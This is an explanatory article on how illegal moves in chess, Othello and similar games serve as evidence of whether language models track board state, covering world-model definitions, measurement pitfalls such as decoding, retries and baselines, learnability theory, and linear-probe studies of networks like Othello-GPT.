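# Illegal moves in chess, Othello and other games as evidence of what language models represent

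## What a model must know to make a legal move

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Given the written record of a chess game, it can produce a next move. A few lines of code can check whether each move is legal in the true position, whereas a claim about history or medicine can be hard to grade. An illegal move is therefore a definite error, and researchers use legality to study what such programs represent internally. When a move is illegal, the model may have represented the position wrongly, misapplied a rule, or gone wrong at a later step. Most of the research concerns chess and Othello, a simpler game with black and white discs.

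### How a language model continues a game

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words or single symbols from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer mixes information from earlier tokens into the vector at the current position. The vectors inside the layers are called activations. The model uses the last of these vectors to compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A decoding rule picks one token, often the most probable, and the program appends it to the text and repeats the computation. Training adjusts the network to make the token that actually came next more probable. If the text so far is x₁…xₜ, training lowers the average of −log p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁…xₜ) over a very large number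 of positions.

Nothing in this procedure refers to a board. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue that we can infer little from the training objective about how a model meets it. They are responding to a deflationary view on which such a program only counts which words tend to follow which. In chess, a network can lower its prediction error by memorising popular openings, by learning that certain squares often follow certain others, by working out where the pieces are, or by mixing these methods.

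Some of the models studied are small networks trained only on game records. Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021), in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, trained one with a 77-token vocabulary in which each square is a single token. Others are general-purpose large language models, a term that van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, use for any large transformer-based model that processes language, code, images or tool commands. Chess is a tiny part of these models' training text, and the prompt may or may not include a picture or description of the board.

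### Chess, and what its move records omit

The letters a to h name the columns (files) of the chessboard, and the numbers 1 to 8 name the rows (ranks). White's pieces start on ranks 1 and 2, and Black's start on ranks 7 and 8. Ranks 1 and 8 each hold a rook, knight, bishop, queen, king, bishop, knight and rook, in order from file a to file h, and pawns fill ranks 2 and 7.

Under the international chess federation's *Laws of Chess* (FIDE, 2022), bishops move along diagonals, rooks along files and ranks, and queens along any of these. None of these pieces can pass over another. A knight jumps two squares in one direction and one to the side. The king moves one square. A pawn moves one square straight ahead, or two on its first move, and captures one square diagonally ahead; on the last rank it becomes a queen, rook, bishop or knight. No piece may land on a piece of its own colour, and no move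 may leave the mover's own king under attack. A knight that is the only piece between its king and an enemy bishop is therefore pinned and cannot move at all.

The legality of castling and en passant depends on earlier moves as well as the current position. In castling, the king moves two squares towards a rook, and the rook lands on the square the king has just crossed. A player loses the right to castle with that rook once either piece has moved. Castling is also illegal while any piece stands between them, or while an enemy piece attacks the king's square, the square it crosses or the square it lands on. En passant lets a pawn capture an enemy pawn that has just advanced two squares and landed beside it, as though the enemy pawn had advanced only one. The capture is legal only on the next move.

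Several of the studies write moves in UCI notation, which Meyer-Kahlen, in *UCI (=universal chess interface)*, describes as part of a protocol for chess programs. A move is written as its start square followed by its end square, as in e2e4. Castling is written as the king's move alone (e1g1), and a promotion adds a letter (e7e8q). The notation does not name the piece being moved. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, point out that it also does not mark castling, check or checkmate. When e1g1 is a castling move, a rook also moves from h1 to f1, but the notation includes neither of the rook's squares. In an en passant capture such as e5d6, the captured pawn is removed from d5, which the notation also omits.

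The state of a game, here, is everything about the position that determines which moves are legal. A diagram of the board can leave some of it out. If White's king moves off its starting square and later returns (e1e2, then e2e1), the diagram may look the same as if the king had never moved, but White can never castle again. FEN, a one-line text description of a position, records the pieces, the side to move, the remaining castling rights, any square where an en passant capture might be possible, and two move counters. The counters are used for draw rules and move numbering and don't affect whether a particular move is legal. *Chess-World-Model* (Walker and Lyons, 2026) turns the FEN description into 75 labels, 64 for the squares and 11 for the rest.

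A model that reads only the moves never receives any of those labels. The state is hidden from it because the text never states it, although the moves so far determine it completely. Working out the state from the starting position and the moves is called state tracking. Walker and Lyons recommend chess for studying this skill because there are few other sources of error. The starting position never varies, each move has exactly one result, and the record contains every move without noise, so any error in the state comes from processing the history incorrectly.

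### Othello

Othello has simpler pieces than chess, but its positions change more from move to move. According to the World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello*, a player places a disc so that a straight row of the opponent's discs lies between the new disc and another disc of the player's colour. Every trapped disc flips to the player's colour. One new disc can trap rows in several directions at once, according to the manual from the software project KDE. A player must flip at least one disc if possible, and otherwise forfeits the turn.

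In the first two moves of the federation's sample game, the disc on d4 changes colour twice, but the record lists only the squares played, "c4 c3". White starts with discs on d4 and e5, and Black with discs on e4 and d5. Black plays c4, which traps d4 between c4 and e4, so d4 turns black. White answers c3, which traps d4 on the diagonal between c3 and e5, so d4 turns white again. Late in a game a disc may have flipped many times, and its current colour depends on the order of moves all over the board.

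A game record may also not show whose turn it is. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained Othello-GPT on records in which each token is the square where a player placed a disc. These records don't mark forfeited turns, so a reader has to infer from the position that one player moved twice in a row.

### From the record to a move

It helps to split the production of a legal move into four steps:

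1. Update the state. Each move mₜ turns the previous state into a new one, sₜ = U(sₜ₋₁, mₜ), where U includes the side effects: the castled rook, the pawn taken en passant, the flipped discs.
2. Apply the rules to the state. This yields the set L(sₜ) of legal moves.
3. Choose a member of that set.
4. Write the chosen move correctly in the required notation.

The steps describe the task, but a network need not carry them out in this order or as separate operations, and it may reach a legal move by a shortcut that skips the first two. Toshniwal and colleagues give a similar breakdown for chess, in which a model must infer whose turn it is, represent the location of every piece, select a piece that can move, and move it legally.

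Any member of L(sₜ) will do for the third step, but a language model spreads probability over all tokens, legal or not, and its training data shape that spread. Balogh and Jelasity observe that ordinary training on strong games gives a network no way to tell an illegal move from a bad one, because neither appears in the data. If the tokeniser gives each square its own token, the model also commits to a start square before it produces the end square. If it chooses a piece that has no legal move, no end square can make the move legal.

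The fourth step depends on the notation. In standard notation, which human players use, kingside castling is written 0-0, and a program that takes moves in UCI may reject that string even though the move is legal. Writing a move in standard notation can also require knowledge of the position. If two knights can reach f3, the player has to specify which one, as in N1f3 or N5f3 (the examples come from FIDE's *Appendix C. Algebraic Notation*), and has to know where both knights are to see that this is needed.

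### One position, five illegal moves

Take a game that opens e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 f1b5 d7d6 e1g1, with Black to move. Both sides have advanced a king's pawn and developed a knight, White has put a bishop on b5, Black has moved the queen's pawn one square, and White has castled. In FEN the position is:

`r1bqkbnr/ppp2ppp/2np4/1B2p3/4P3/5N2/PPPP1PPP/RNBQ1RK1 b kq - 1 4`

The ranks run from 8 down to 1, capital letters are White's pieces, and digits give the number of empty squares. The letter b means Black is to move, and kq means only Black can still castle. Each of the following replies is illegal but would be legal on some incorrect version of the board.

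| Reply | Why it is illegal | A wrong board that would allow it |
|---|---|---|
| b8a6 | The knight has left b8, so the square is empty | The knight arrived on c6 without leaving b8 |
| c6d4 | The knight is pinned: it alone shields the king on e8 from the bishop on b5 | Black's queen's pawn is still on d7 |
| a8a5 | Black's pawn on a7 blocks the rook | The pawn on a7 is missing |
| e5e6 | Pawns do not move backwards, and Black's pawns move down the board | The piece on e5 is a rook or queen |
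| f8d6 | Black's own pawn is on d6 | Black's queen's pawn is still on d7 |

The bishop move f8d6 has two possible explanations. The model's internal board may have missed the move d7d6. On that board d6 is empty, the path through e7 is clear, and the bishop move is legal. Or the board may have been right, and the model may have neglected the rule against landing on one's own piece. The first failure belongs to step 1 and the second to step 2, but both produce the same output. The knight move c6d4 is ambiguous in the same way, because if the model's board still had a pawn on d7, that pawn would block the pin on the knight.

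The rook move a8a5 is a little more informative. No move in the record touches a7, so a missed update cannot explain the error. Either the model lost track of a pawn that has been there since the start, or it let the rook pass through that pawn. A missed update could explain the knight move b8a6, but only a particular kind. If the internal board had missed b8c6 entirely, the bishop on b5 would be checking Black's king, and b8a6 would still be illegal because it leaves the king in check. A single failed update is enough only if the board has the knight on both b8 and c6. Such ambiguity is a large part of why researchers disagree about how much one illegal move can prove.

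Legal moves are also ambiguous, which is easier to overlook. Black has 27 legal moves in the true position. On the outdated board, with the queen's pawn still on d7, Black would have 30, and 19 of those are also legal in the true position. A program that used the outdated board, applied the rules perfectly and picked a move at random would therefore make a legal move almost two times in three, so one legal move is weak evidence that a program has the correct board.

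### What "world model" means

Much of the interest in these errors comes from the claim that language models contain a "world model". *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls the term's meaning "surprisingly ambiguous". In planning research it usually means something that predicts the effects of actions, while in work on board games it usually means an internal representation from which one can recover the state. Researchers in that area disagree about what else a world model requires.

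Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, a "world model", give the weak sense a precise form. Let w be the world, here a game in progress, and let α(w) be the input that the network receives, here the list of moves. Cut the network at some layer and call the part below the cut f₁, so that f₁(α(w)) is a vector of activations. Let φ(w) be the aspect of the world that interests us, for example which piece stands on each square. The activations contain a world model if some simple function g recovers that aspect:

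g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

In practice, the equality only needs to hold to a good approximation. The function g is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict the state from the activations. It has to be simple because a powerful enough probe could compute the state itself by replaying the game from traces of the moves, and researchers would then learn nothing about the network from its success.

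This definition concerns what is inside the network, so good behaviour alone does not satisfy it. Li and colleagues give the example of a program that predicts tic-tac-toe boards perfectly from a lookup table, and they see no point in saying that it has a model of the game. They also add conditions to exclude trivial cases. A world model is *learned* only if no comparably simple function could read it straight from the input. In Othello, the list of moves shows almost directly which squares are occupied, so finding occupied squares in the activations shows very little, whereas working out the colour of a disc takes real computation. A world model is *emergent* only if no simple function could read it from the output. Walker and Lyons train their networks to output the board itself, so a board found in those networks' activations would not count as emergent.

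The condition about learning is easy to fail outside games. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) revisited published results in which probes on language models had recovered facts such as the locations of places and the death years of historical figures. He repeated the analysis with static word vectors, which assign each word one fixed vector based on the words that appear near it in text. These vectors alone accounted for roughly 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in both locations and death years. The language models did considerably better, so they may represent more than the static vectors do, but a successful probe still needs a baseline. Chess probes need one too, because a guess based on where pieces usually stand would often be right.

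The strong sense requires a representation that the model uses, that is coherent, and that stays valid in new situations. Li and colleagues define use causally, by whether the represented state determines some aspect of the output. Researchers test this by editing the activations so that the probe decodes a different board, then checking whether the predicted moves change accordingly. If the represented state fully determines the output, the model is *causally complete*, which Li and colleagues consider unlikely for anything as broad as ChatGPT. They expect such systems to have at most *local* world models, which operate only for some kinds of input. Their definition covers only the representation of the current state, and they leave the effects of actions to future work.

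Coherence concerns how states relate to one another. The sequences e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 and g1f3 b8c6 e2e4 e7e5 lead to the same board with the same legal moves, so a model with a coherent representation should treat the same continuations as legal after both. Balogh and Jelasity give a behavioural criterion. They describe the true world model as a function W that maps each legal sequence s to the set W(s) of its legal continuations. A model is *sound* if it selects a move in W(s) after every legal sequence s that has a continuation. These sequences include out-of-distribution ones, meaning legal play of a kind that is rare or absent in the training data, such as random moves for a model trained on human games. A probe that reads the board correctly in ordinary games cannot establish that a model is sound.

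A single network can meet one of these requirements and fail another. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) describes a transformer that navigates city streets. Its activations contain an accurate map of the intersections and the streets between them, and interventions confirm that the network uses this map to navigate. But on unfamiliar routes, the signal for its current position weakens, features for the wrong intersections interfere, and the network makes illegal moves.

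## How illegal moves are counted

How reliable a model looks depends on the measure. Balogh and Jelasity trained chess networks that moved legally in 99.75 to 99.98% of test positions, yet none of them was sound. A sound network would move legally after every legal sequence of moves, whereas the percentage is an average over ordinary games. Other measures fall between these two in strictness, and each misses something.

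### The top choice and the probability behind it

Studies of small networks usually report how often the network's most probable next move, given the moves so far, is legal. Li and colleagues checked this for Othello-GPT at every step of every held-out game. The error rate was 0.01% for a network trained on randomly generated games and 5.17% for one trained on championship games. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) uses the same measure and adds a harder version, in which the model has to produce two moves at once.

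The top choice ignores the rest of the distribution. Suppose a network gives 30% of its probability to one illegal move and 10% to each of seven legal ones. Its top choice is illegal, although 70% of the probability is on legal moves. Another network might give 60% to one legal move and scatter 40% over illegal ones, and its top choice would be legal. A second measure therefore adds up the probability on illegal moves:

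Σ M(a | s), summed over all moves a that are not in W(s)

Here M(a | s) is the probability that the network gives to move a after the sequence s, and W(s) is again the set of legal continuations. The sum is the illegal-move rate we would get by sampling moves in proportion to their probability. It is 30% for the first network and 40% for the second.

The decoding rule affects how often a model that gives some probability to illegal moves actually plays one. Balogh and Jelasity had a network trained on 16 million human games play Black, while White played the legal moves to which the same network gave the highest probability. An illegal move occurred in 28.7% of games when Black always played its most probable move, and in 62.3% when it sampled from its four most probable moves.

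Many experimenters also lower the temperature, a setting T that raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. In *LLM CHESS*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) used T = 0.3 for most of the general-purpose models they tested. At that setting, an illegal option that was a tenth as likely as the top option becomes about one two-thousandth as likely.

### From single moves to whole games

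If each of a model's moves is legal with probability p, and its errors are independent, the probability that it makes n moves without an illegal one is pⁿ. Over a game in which the model makes 40 moves, that probability is about 96% if 99.9% of its moves are legal, 67% if 99% are, and 13% if 95% are.

In practice errors cluster, so the formula predicts too few games without mistakes. Data from Walker and Lyons can be used to check this, although their networks output states rather than moves. Their main measure, exact state accuracy, is the share of positions for which a network gets all 75 labels of the state right. This is much stricter than the share of correct labels. Their smallest transformer got 95.83% of labels right but only 26.69% of states. A larger transformer got 99.86% of states exactly right on human games. With about 70 positions per game, independent errors would leave about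 91% of games free of mistakes, but 97.35% had none. The wrong states all fell in 265 of the 10,000 games, with between three and four in each on average. A smaller network of a different design got 96.57% of states exactly right. Independent errors would leave about 9% of its games free of mistakes, but 64% had none.

A network's mistake about the state can persist. If it loses track of a knight, it may have the piece in the wrong place for several moves. Some positions are also harder than others. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, tested general-purpose models on common opening positions, on positions after ten random moves by each side, and on boards with pieces on random squares. The player to move was in check on 54% of the random boards, and the positions in check produced between 57 and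 97% of the illegal moves, depending on the model. Balogh and Jelasity found that many of their networks became very unreliable once a game ran past 150 moves, the length of the longest games in their training data.

Clustering also affects the margin of error, because 4,000 moves from a hundred games are not 4,000 independent observations. Walker and Lyons compute their confidence intervals by resampling complete games, which keeps related errors together.

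Some researchers report the number of illegal moves per game instead. This average hides how the errors are distributed. A model that averages one illegal move per game could make one in every game, or ten in one game out of ten and none in the others. The count also depends on how long games last, since a model that forfeits early has less time to make illegal moves. When Kolasani and colleagues tested models against a random opponent, games lasted 94 moves on average for reasoning models and 74 for other models, counting both sides' moves.

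Exact state accuracy is also an imperfect guide to legality. An error in a move counter makes the state wrong without changing which moves are legal. As the earlier examples showed, the chosen move is often legal even when the board is wrong, and it can be illegal when the board is correct.

### How retries hide errors

Most harnesses for general-purpose models let the model try again after an illegal move, and some studies then report only forfeits. Suppose a model forfeits after four illegal attempts at the same move, and each attempt independently has a 10% chance of being illegal. The chance of forfeiting on any given move is 0.1⁴, or 0.01%. Over 40 moves, the model would forfeit about 0.4% of its games but make at least one illegal attempt in 98.5% of them.

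Independence is an even worse assumption here than before, since all four attempts concern the same position. A model that always fails in 2% of positions and fails about 8% of the time in the others would still have an error rate of 10% on first attempts, but it would forfeit about 2% of turns, two hundred times as many as if the attempts were independent. A model that always takes its top choice and receives an unchanged prompt will repeat the same illegal move four times. Retries help only if the harness samples moves or tells the model that its move was illegal.

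Retry rules vary widely. *ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) allows five retries before the model forfeits. Kolasani and colleagues allow up to ten conversational turns for each move, with up to three attempts in each turn. A forfeit rate measured in one of these harnesses is therefore weak evidence of what the rate would be in the other.

### Soundness and completeness

Soundness belongs to a network together with its decoding rule. If m(s) is the move that the rule picks after the sequence s, Balogh and Jelasity's condition is that, for every legal sequence s with W(s) ≠ ∅,

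m(s) ∈ W(s)

The decoding rule matters because a network normally gives every token a probability above zero. With unrestricted sampling, such a network has some chance of producing an illegal move, but it might never produce one if it always took its top choice.

No sample of games can establish soundness, although one counterexample refutes it. If 10,000 positions drawn independently from human games produce no illegal move, the error rate on such positions is probably below 0.03%. This estimate doesn't cover legal sequences that people never play, so Balogh and Jelasity test models against an opponent that chooses legal moves to provoke illegal ones.

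Completeness, the converse of soundness, means that the model can produce every legal continuation of every legal sequence. A player that always moves legally but never castles is sound but incomplete. A model with both properties permits exactly the legal games. Measuring completeness requires a somewhat arbitrary cut-off for how probable a move must be to count as permitted. Liu and colleagues avoid this by giving a model the position in FEN and asking for all the legal moves of the piece on a given square. Precision, the share of listed moves that are legal, corresponds to soundness, and recall, the share of legal moves that the model lists, corresponds to completeness. DeepSeek-V3 had a precision of 81.8% and a recall of 75.3%.

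Learning both properties from examples of legal play alone is impossible in general. E. Mark Gold proved this in 1967 for a learner that sees the members of an unknown set one by one and must eventually settle on the right set. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) gives a short proof, slightly simplified here, that uses integers in place of sentences or games. The hidden set is either all the integers or all the integers from some starting point upwards. An adversary reveals −1, 0, 1, 2 and so on. The learner must eventually name "everything from −1 upwards", because that could be the hidden set. The adversary then reveals −2 and continues upwards until the learner names "everything from −2 upwards", then reveals −3, and so on. Continued forever, this process reveals every integer, so the hidden set is all the integers, and the learner has named a wrong set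 infinitely many times.

*On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) traces the difficulty to over-generalisation. A learner might, for example, infer rules that let a king castle out of check. Every legal game of ordinary chess is also legal under those rules, so the learner cannot discover from any number of ordinary games that the rules are too generous, though it could from a single example labelled as illegal. The learner could instead always choose the narrowest rules that fit, but in the integer game this strategy fails whenever the hidden set is all the integers.

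Producing only valid examples is easier than identifying the language. In the integer game, a learner can always answer with the largest number so far plus one, which is correct whichever set is hidden. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that for every countable list of candidate languages, some algorithm will produce only new and valid strings after finitely many examples, though it may have to draw them from an ever narrower part of the language. *Representative Language Generation* (2025) cites a proof that requiring full breadth makes the task as hard as Gold's.

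These theorems do not strictly apply to board games. An Othello game has at most 60 moves, and chess games also have a maximum length under the 75-move rule, which ends a game in a draw after 75 moves by each side without a capture or pawn move. The number of legal games is therefore finite, and a learner that saw all of them would know the rules completely. No training set comes close to including them all, so over-generalisation remains a problem in practice. A low illegal-move rate is at best evidence of soundness, and a model can achieve it without learning the full rules.

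### What a guesser would score

A legality rate is hard to interpret without a baseline. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) report in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that Othello-GPT has a vocabulary of 60 tokens. Four of these are legal on the first move, so a uniform random guess on that move would be legal 6.7% of the time. Li and colleagues measured an error rate of 93.29% over whole games for an untrained copy of the network. In chess, Walker and Lyons found 1,968 different moves in ten million games, counted by start square, end square and promotion piece. Pleiss and colleagues' sets of positions averaged between 20 and 31 legal moves per position, so a uniform random guess from the 1,968 would be legal only 1 to 1.6% of the time.

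Uniform guessing is a weak baseline, however. Late in an Othello game, a player who knows only that squares cannot be reused does much better. If ten squares are empty and four of them are legal, picking an empty square at random gives a legal move 40% of the time. The chess equivalent is a player that ignores most of the board and makes a common reply to the last move. Liu and colleagues gave models only the moves of a game, 47 conversational turns on average, with no board and no list of legal moves. After reading the answers, they judged that three models without a separate reasoning phase were mostly continuing from the opponent's last move and "more like guessing". Those models, or closely related versions, still moved legally in 73 to 79% of positions. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that tried to reconstruct the board, moved legally in only 44.6%.

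A model's written answers are imperfect evidence of how it chose its move, because a network can track pieces in its activations without writing anything down. Still, a 75% legality rate from the move record alone is weak evidence of state tracking unless the experimenter shows that a player relying on common replies would score lower.

### What the harness shows and what it counts

The harness also determines which of the four steps from record to move the model has to perform. Kolasani and colleagues provide no move history by default, but a model can request the current board and a list of legal moves. The model never has to track the game, so an illegal move cannot result from a failure to do so. What the harness provides has a large effect on the rate of illegal moves. In tests by Liu and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 chose a legal move 97.5% of the time with a list of legal moves and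 71.6% with the board alone.

Papers also differ in how they count answers that contain no readable move. Kolasani and colleagues count invalid actions separately from illegal moves, and Liu and colleagues do the same with parsing errors. Pleiss and colleagues count everything that is not a legal move as illegal, including answers cut off by a length limit. On their random boards, this gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 an illegal-move rate of 72.0%, which includes failures to follow the format. The limit had cut off 200 of its 500 answers, all of which began with free-text reasoning that the prompt had forbidden. Without the cut-off answers the rate was 54.3%, but this leaves out positions that may have been harder and in which the model might also have broken the rules of chess.

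The illegal-move rate also depends on the notation a model uses. Pleiss and colleagues asked for each move in both standard and UCI notation within the same answer. Averaged over their three sets of positions, GPT-3.5's illegal-move rate was 74.7% in standard notation and 80.3% in UCI, while GPT-4o's was 41.5% in standard notation and 36.7% in UCI. Illegal moves can also affect scores for playing strength. The same researchers count an illegal move as a loss of 1,000 centipawns, or ten pawns, so a model's average can improve because it makes fewer illegal moves, even if its legal moves are no better.

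For two illegal-move rates to be comparable, both reports have to state:

- whether the rate is a share of attempts, turns or games, and how many games it covers;
- the decoding rule and temperature;
- how many retries the model gets, what feedback comes with them, and whether the rate refers to first attempts;
- the notation, any length limit, and the treatment of unreadable or ambiguous answers;
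- whether the model receives the move history, the board or the legal moves, or can request them;
- where the positions come from, how long the games are, and what a simple guesser would score on them.

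## Decoding the board from a model's activations

A network can output a legal move by using a shortcut, or an illegal one despite representing the board correctly, so researchers also look for the board in the network's activations. If the network tracks the position, its activations should encode it. Researchers usually test this with a probe, the small classifier described earlier, which takes one activation vector and predicts what is on a given square.

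### How to train a probe

The procedure is much the same in every study:

1. Record the activations. The experimenter freezes the network, feeds it the moves of a game, and saves the vector that a chosen layer produces after each move. In Othello-GPT each vector has 512 numbers.
2. Label the squares. An ordinary game program replays the same moves and lists the true contents of all 64 squares after each one. Othello needs three labels (black, white and empty). Chess needs 13, for six types of piece in two colours and the empty square.
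3. Fit a classifier for each square. A linear probe multiplies the activation vector x by a matrix W with one row per label, which gives each label a score. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities: p = softmax(Wx). Training changes W to make the true labels more probable and leaves the network alone. A non-linear probe has an extra step, p = softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂x)), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.
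4. Test the probe on games that played no part in training it.
5. Repeat everything on a copy of the network with random weights.

Each row of W is a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far x points in that direction. A linear probe for the whole Othello board therefore consists of 64 × 3 = 192 directions. If the probe succeeds, weighted sums of the activations are enough to identify the state of each square. Later layers also begin by taking weighted sums, so they could easily use information in this form.

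The last step matters because the activations of a network with random weights still contain information about the moves. A probe can recover part of the board from them, so only accuracy above that of the random network can be due to what the trained network learned.

### Othello-GPT

Li and colleagues trained one version of the network on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 112,000 championship games. Both have eight layers. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) gives their size as 25.3 million parameters (adjustable numbers), far fewer than general-purpose models typically have.

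Li and colleagues tested whether memorised games could explain the 0.01% error rate of the version trained on random games. They picked one of the four possible first moves, removed every game that began with it, and trained another copy on the rest. This removed a quarter of all possible games, but the new copy's error rate was still only 0.02%.

Later tests found situations in which the network is more likely to make an illegal move. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, ran the released network on 1,000 new random games. Its top choice was legal in 99.94% of all positions, but in only 98.67% of positions that followed a forfeited turn, which the game record does not mark. Cao and colleagues looked beyond the top choice and found that the chance of sampling an illegal move grew during the game, reaching 7.1% at move 58.

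The non-linear probes of Li and colleagues were most accurate on the seventh layer, where they mislabelled 1.7% of squares, or about one per board. On the same layer of an untrained copy, they mislabelled 26.2%. The error rate was 11.3% in the first layer and fell steadily up to the seventh, as one would expect if the network works out the board in stages. For the network trained on championship games, the lowest error rate was 9.4%. That network made more illegal moves, and its board was also harder to decode.

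The test was somewhat lenient because Li and colleagues split pairs of activations and labels at random into training and test sets, rather than assigning each whole game to one set. Successive positions in an Othello game are often similar, so some test positions probably closely resembled training positions. This cannot explain the gap between 1.7% and 26.2%, because the untrained network had the same advantage and later studies that kept each game in a single set got equally good results.

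### Black and white, or mine and yours

Linear probes did badly. Their lowest error rate was 20.4% on the trained network and 26.7% on the untrained one, and Li and colleagues concluded that any representation of the board did not have a simple linear form. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting test questions in training data, warns against drawing strong conclusions from such failures. A failed linear probe shows only that the property, as labelled, is not linearly decodable at that point in the network.

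In this case the labels were the problem. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, kept the same network but relabelled each disc as "mine" if it belonged to the player to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. In the sample game "c4 c3" from earlier, the disc on e4 stays black throughout, but its label changes from "yours" after c4, when it is White's turn, to "mine" after c3, when it is Black's turn.

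Othello's rules are simpler when stated in terms of "mine" and "yours" than in terms of black and white. Whichever colour I am playing, a legal move traps some of your discs between my new disc and one I already have on the board. A network that stores "mine" and "yours" can therefore use one rule for both players, whereas a network that stores colours needs two rules or an extra step.

A linear probe for colour then fails because colour depends on the product of two features. Let m be +1 if a disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be +1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. The disc is black exactly when m × t = +1. Suppose the activations carry m and t along separate directions, and a linear probe computes am + bt + k and classifies the disc as black when the result is positive. The disc is black when m and t are both +1 and also when both are −1,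 so a + b + k and −a − b + k must both be positive. Adding them shows that k must be positive. The disc is white in the other two cases, so a − b + k and −a + b + k must both be negative, and adding these shows that k must be negative. No choice of a, b and k can therefore satisfy all four conditions. A non-linear probe can avoid this problem by computing m × t.

With the new labels, linear probes on the best layer labelled 99.6% of squares correctly in 1,000 separate test games, compared with 75.0% with the old labels. Always guessing the most common label for that square at that point in the game gave 61.8%. The study also reports 34 to 37% for an untrained network, but these figures are hard to use as a baseline because always answering "empty" would score higher.

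Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) trained their own copy of the network for *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* and got almost the same contrast, 75.8% against 99.5%. Both teams also found a likely source of the encoding. Many of the network's attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier moves, attend only to every other move. Some attend to the moves of the player whose turn it is, and others to the opponent's.

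The probes also show the order in which the network recovers different facts. Nanda and colleagues could tell empty squares from occupied ones, the easy part of the task, with 98.9% accuracy after only the attention heads of the first layer had run. A linear probe for the discs that the latest move flipped reached its best score only near the seventh layer.

Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, tested whether the ordinary linear probe's 192 directions, one for each of three labels on each of 64 squares, share a structure. Their probe learns one vector r for each square, one vector f for each label, and a map that turns the activations into a matrix B. The score for label c on square s is rₛᵀBf꜀, so every square uses the same three label vectors. The probe still reached 99% accuracy with 57.5% of the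 parameters of the ordinary linear probe. Two numbers per label were enough, one separating empty squares from occupied ones and the other separating "mine" from "yours". The square vectors also formed a curved surface on which the board's rows and columns are visible. The network seems to represent each disc by combining a place with an owner, in much the same way across the board.

### Seven language models without probes

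All these results come from one small model design. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models on Othello, from the smallest GPT-2 to seven-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. Each model's top choice was illegal less than 0.1% of the time after training on the full set of random games.

They also compared the models with one another instead of using a probe, which they consider prone to spurious correlations and unable to show how a model arranges information overall. They took the final-layer vectors F₁ and F₂ that two models produce for the same games and looked for a linear map W that brings WF₁ as close as possible to F₂. The supervised version is given pairs of vectors from the same point in the same game. The unsupervised version, which has no such pairs, trains a second network to distinguish mapped vectors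 from the second model's own vectors and adjusts the map until that network can no longer tell them apart.

Yuan and Søgaard report that a model trained only on moves can identify the right positions on a board without labelled examples, with up to 99% accuracy. They call this "unsupervised grounding". Similarities between pairs of models ranged from 69 to 97%. In a separate check on individual positions, the square with the vector closest to that of the predicted move was next to the predicted move's square on the board.

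Yuan and Søgaard consider this similarity between models stronger evidence than the probes, but it is doubtful that it better shows whether a model represents the current position. The models compared had trained on only 20,000 games. BART and Mistral still made illegal moves in 31.7% and 34.4% of random-game positions, yet their similarity on such games was 97.2%, the highest in the comparison. Both might represent which squares are adjacent, or just the number of moves so far, without correctly representing who owns each disc. The comparison also lists no score for untrained networks, which receive the same moves and might resemble one another too. The study does show that different designs learn similar things from Othello games, including something of the board's layout.

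### Chess, and the strength of the players

The board could be decoded most accurately from the version of Othello-GPT trained on random games. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) asked whether a large enough set of human games would work as well, and trained two networks on 16 million human chess games, one with eight layers and 25 million parameters and the other with 16 layers and 50 million. The networks read standard notation one character at a time, so that Nf3 takes three tokens, and they made legal moves 99.6% and 99.8% of the time, respectively. Memorizing whole games cannot explain this, because in a sample of 100 games that a network played, every one had departed from the training data by the tenth turn.

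Karvonen followed the mine/yours scheme by fitting one set of linear probes for White's moves and another for Black's. On 10,000 unseen games, the probes labelled 99.1% of squares correctly in the smaller network and 99.6% in the larger. In untrained networks, they labelled 75.0% and 74.7% correctly.

An untrained network scores so well because many squares are empty and many pieces stay on their starting squares for a long time. Scoring each type of piece separately corrects for this. The F1 score combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. For the player's own knights, it was 0.997 in the larger trained network and 0.499 in the untrained one. For empty squares, even the untrained network reached 0.818. All 13 labels scored above 0.97 in both trained networks.

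Accuracy per square makes the decoding of the whole board look more reliable than it is. If errors were independent, 99.6% accuracy per square would mean that only about 77% of 64-square boards had no mistakes.

The same activations contained information about the players' strength. Elo ratings, which are higher for stronger players, did not appear in the text given to the networks. Karvonen trained a linear probe on the activations between turns 25 and 35 to distinguish players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050. It was right 90.5% of the time for the larger network and 69.3% for an untrained copy of that network. This information is useful for predicting human moves because weak and strong players choose differently in the same position. When Karvonen began 4,000 games with random moves, the probe classified 99.4% of them as played by weak players, which may partly explain why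 the networks played much worse from such positions.

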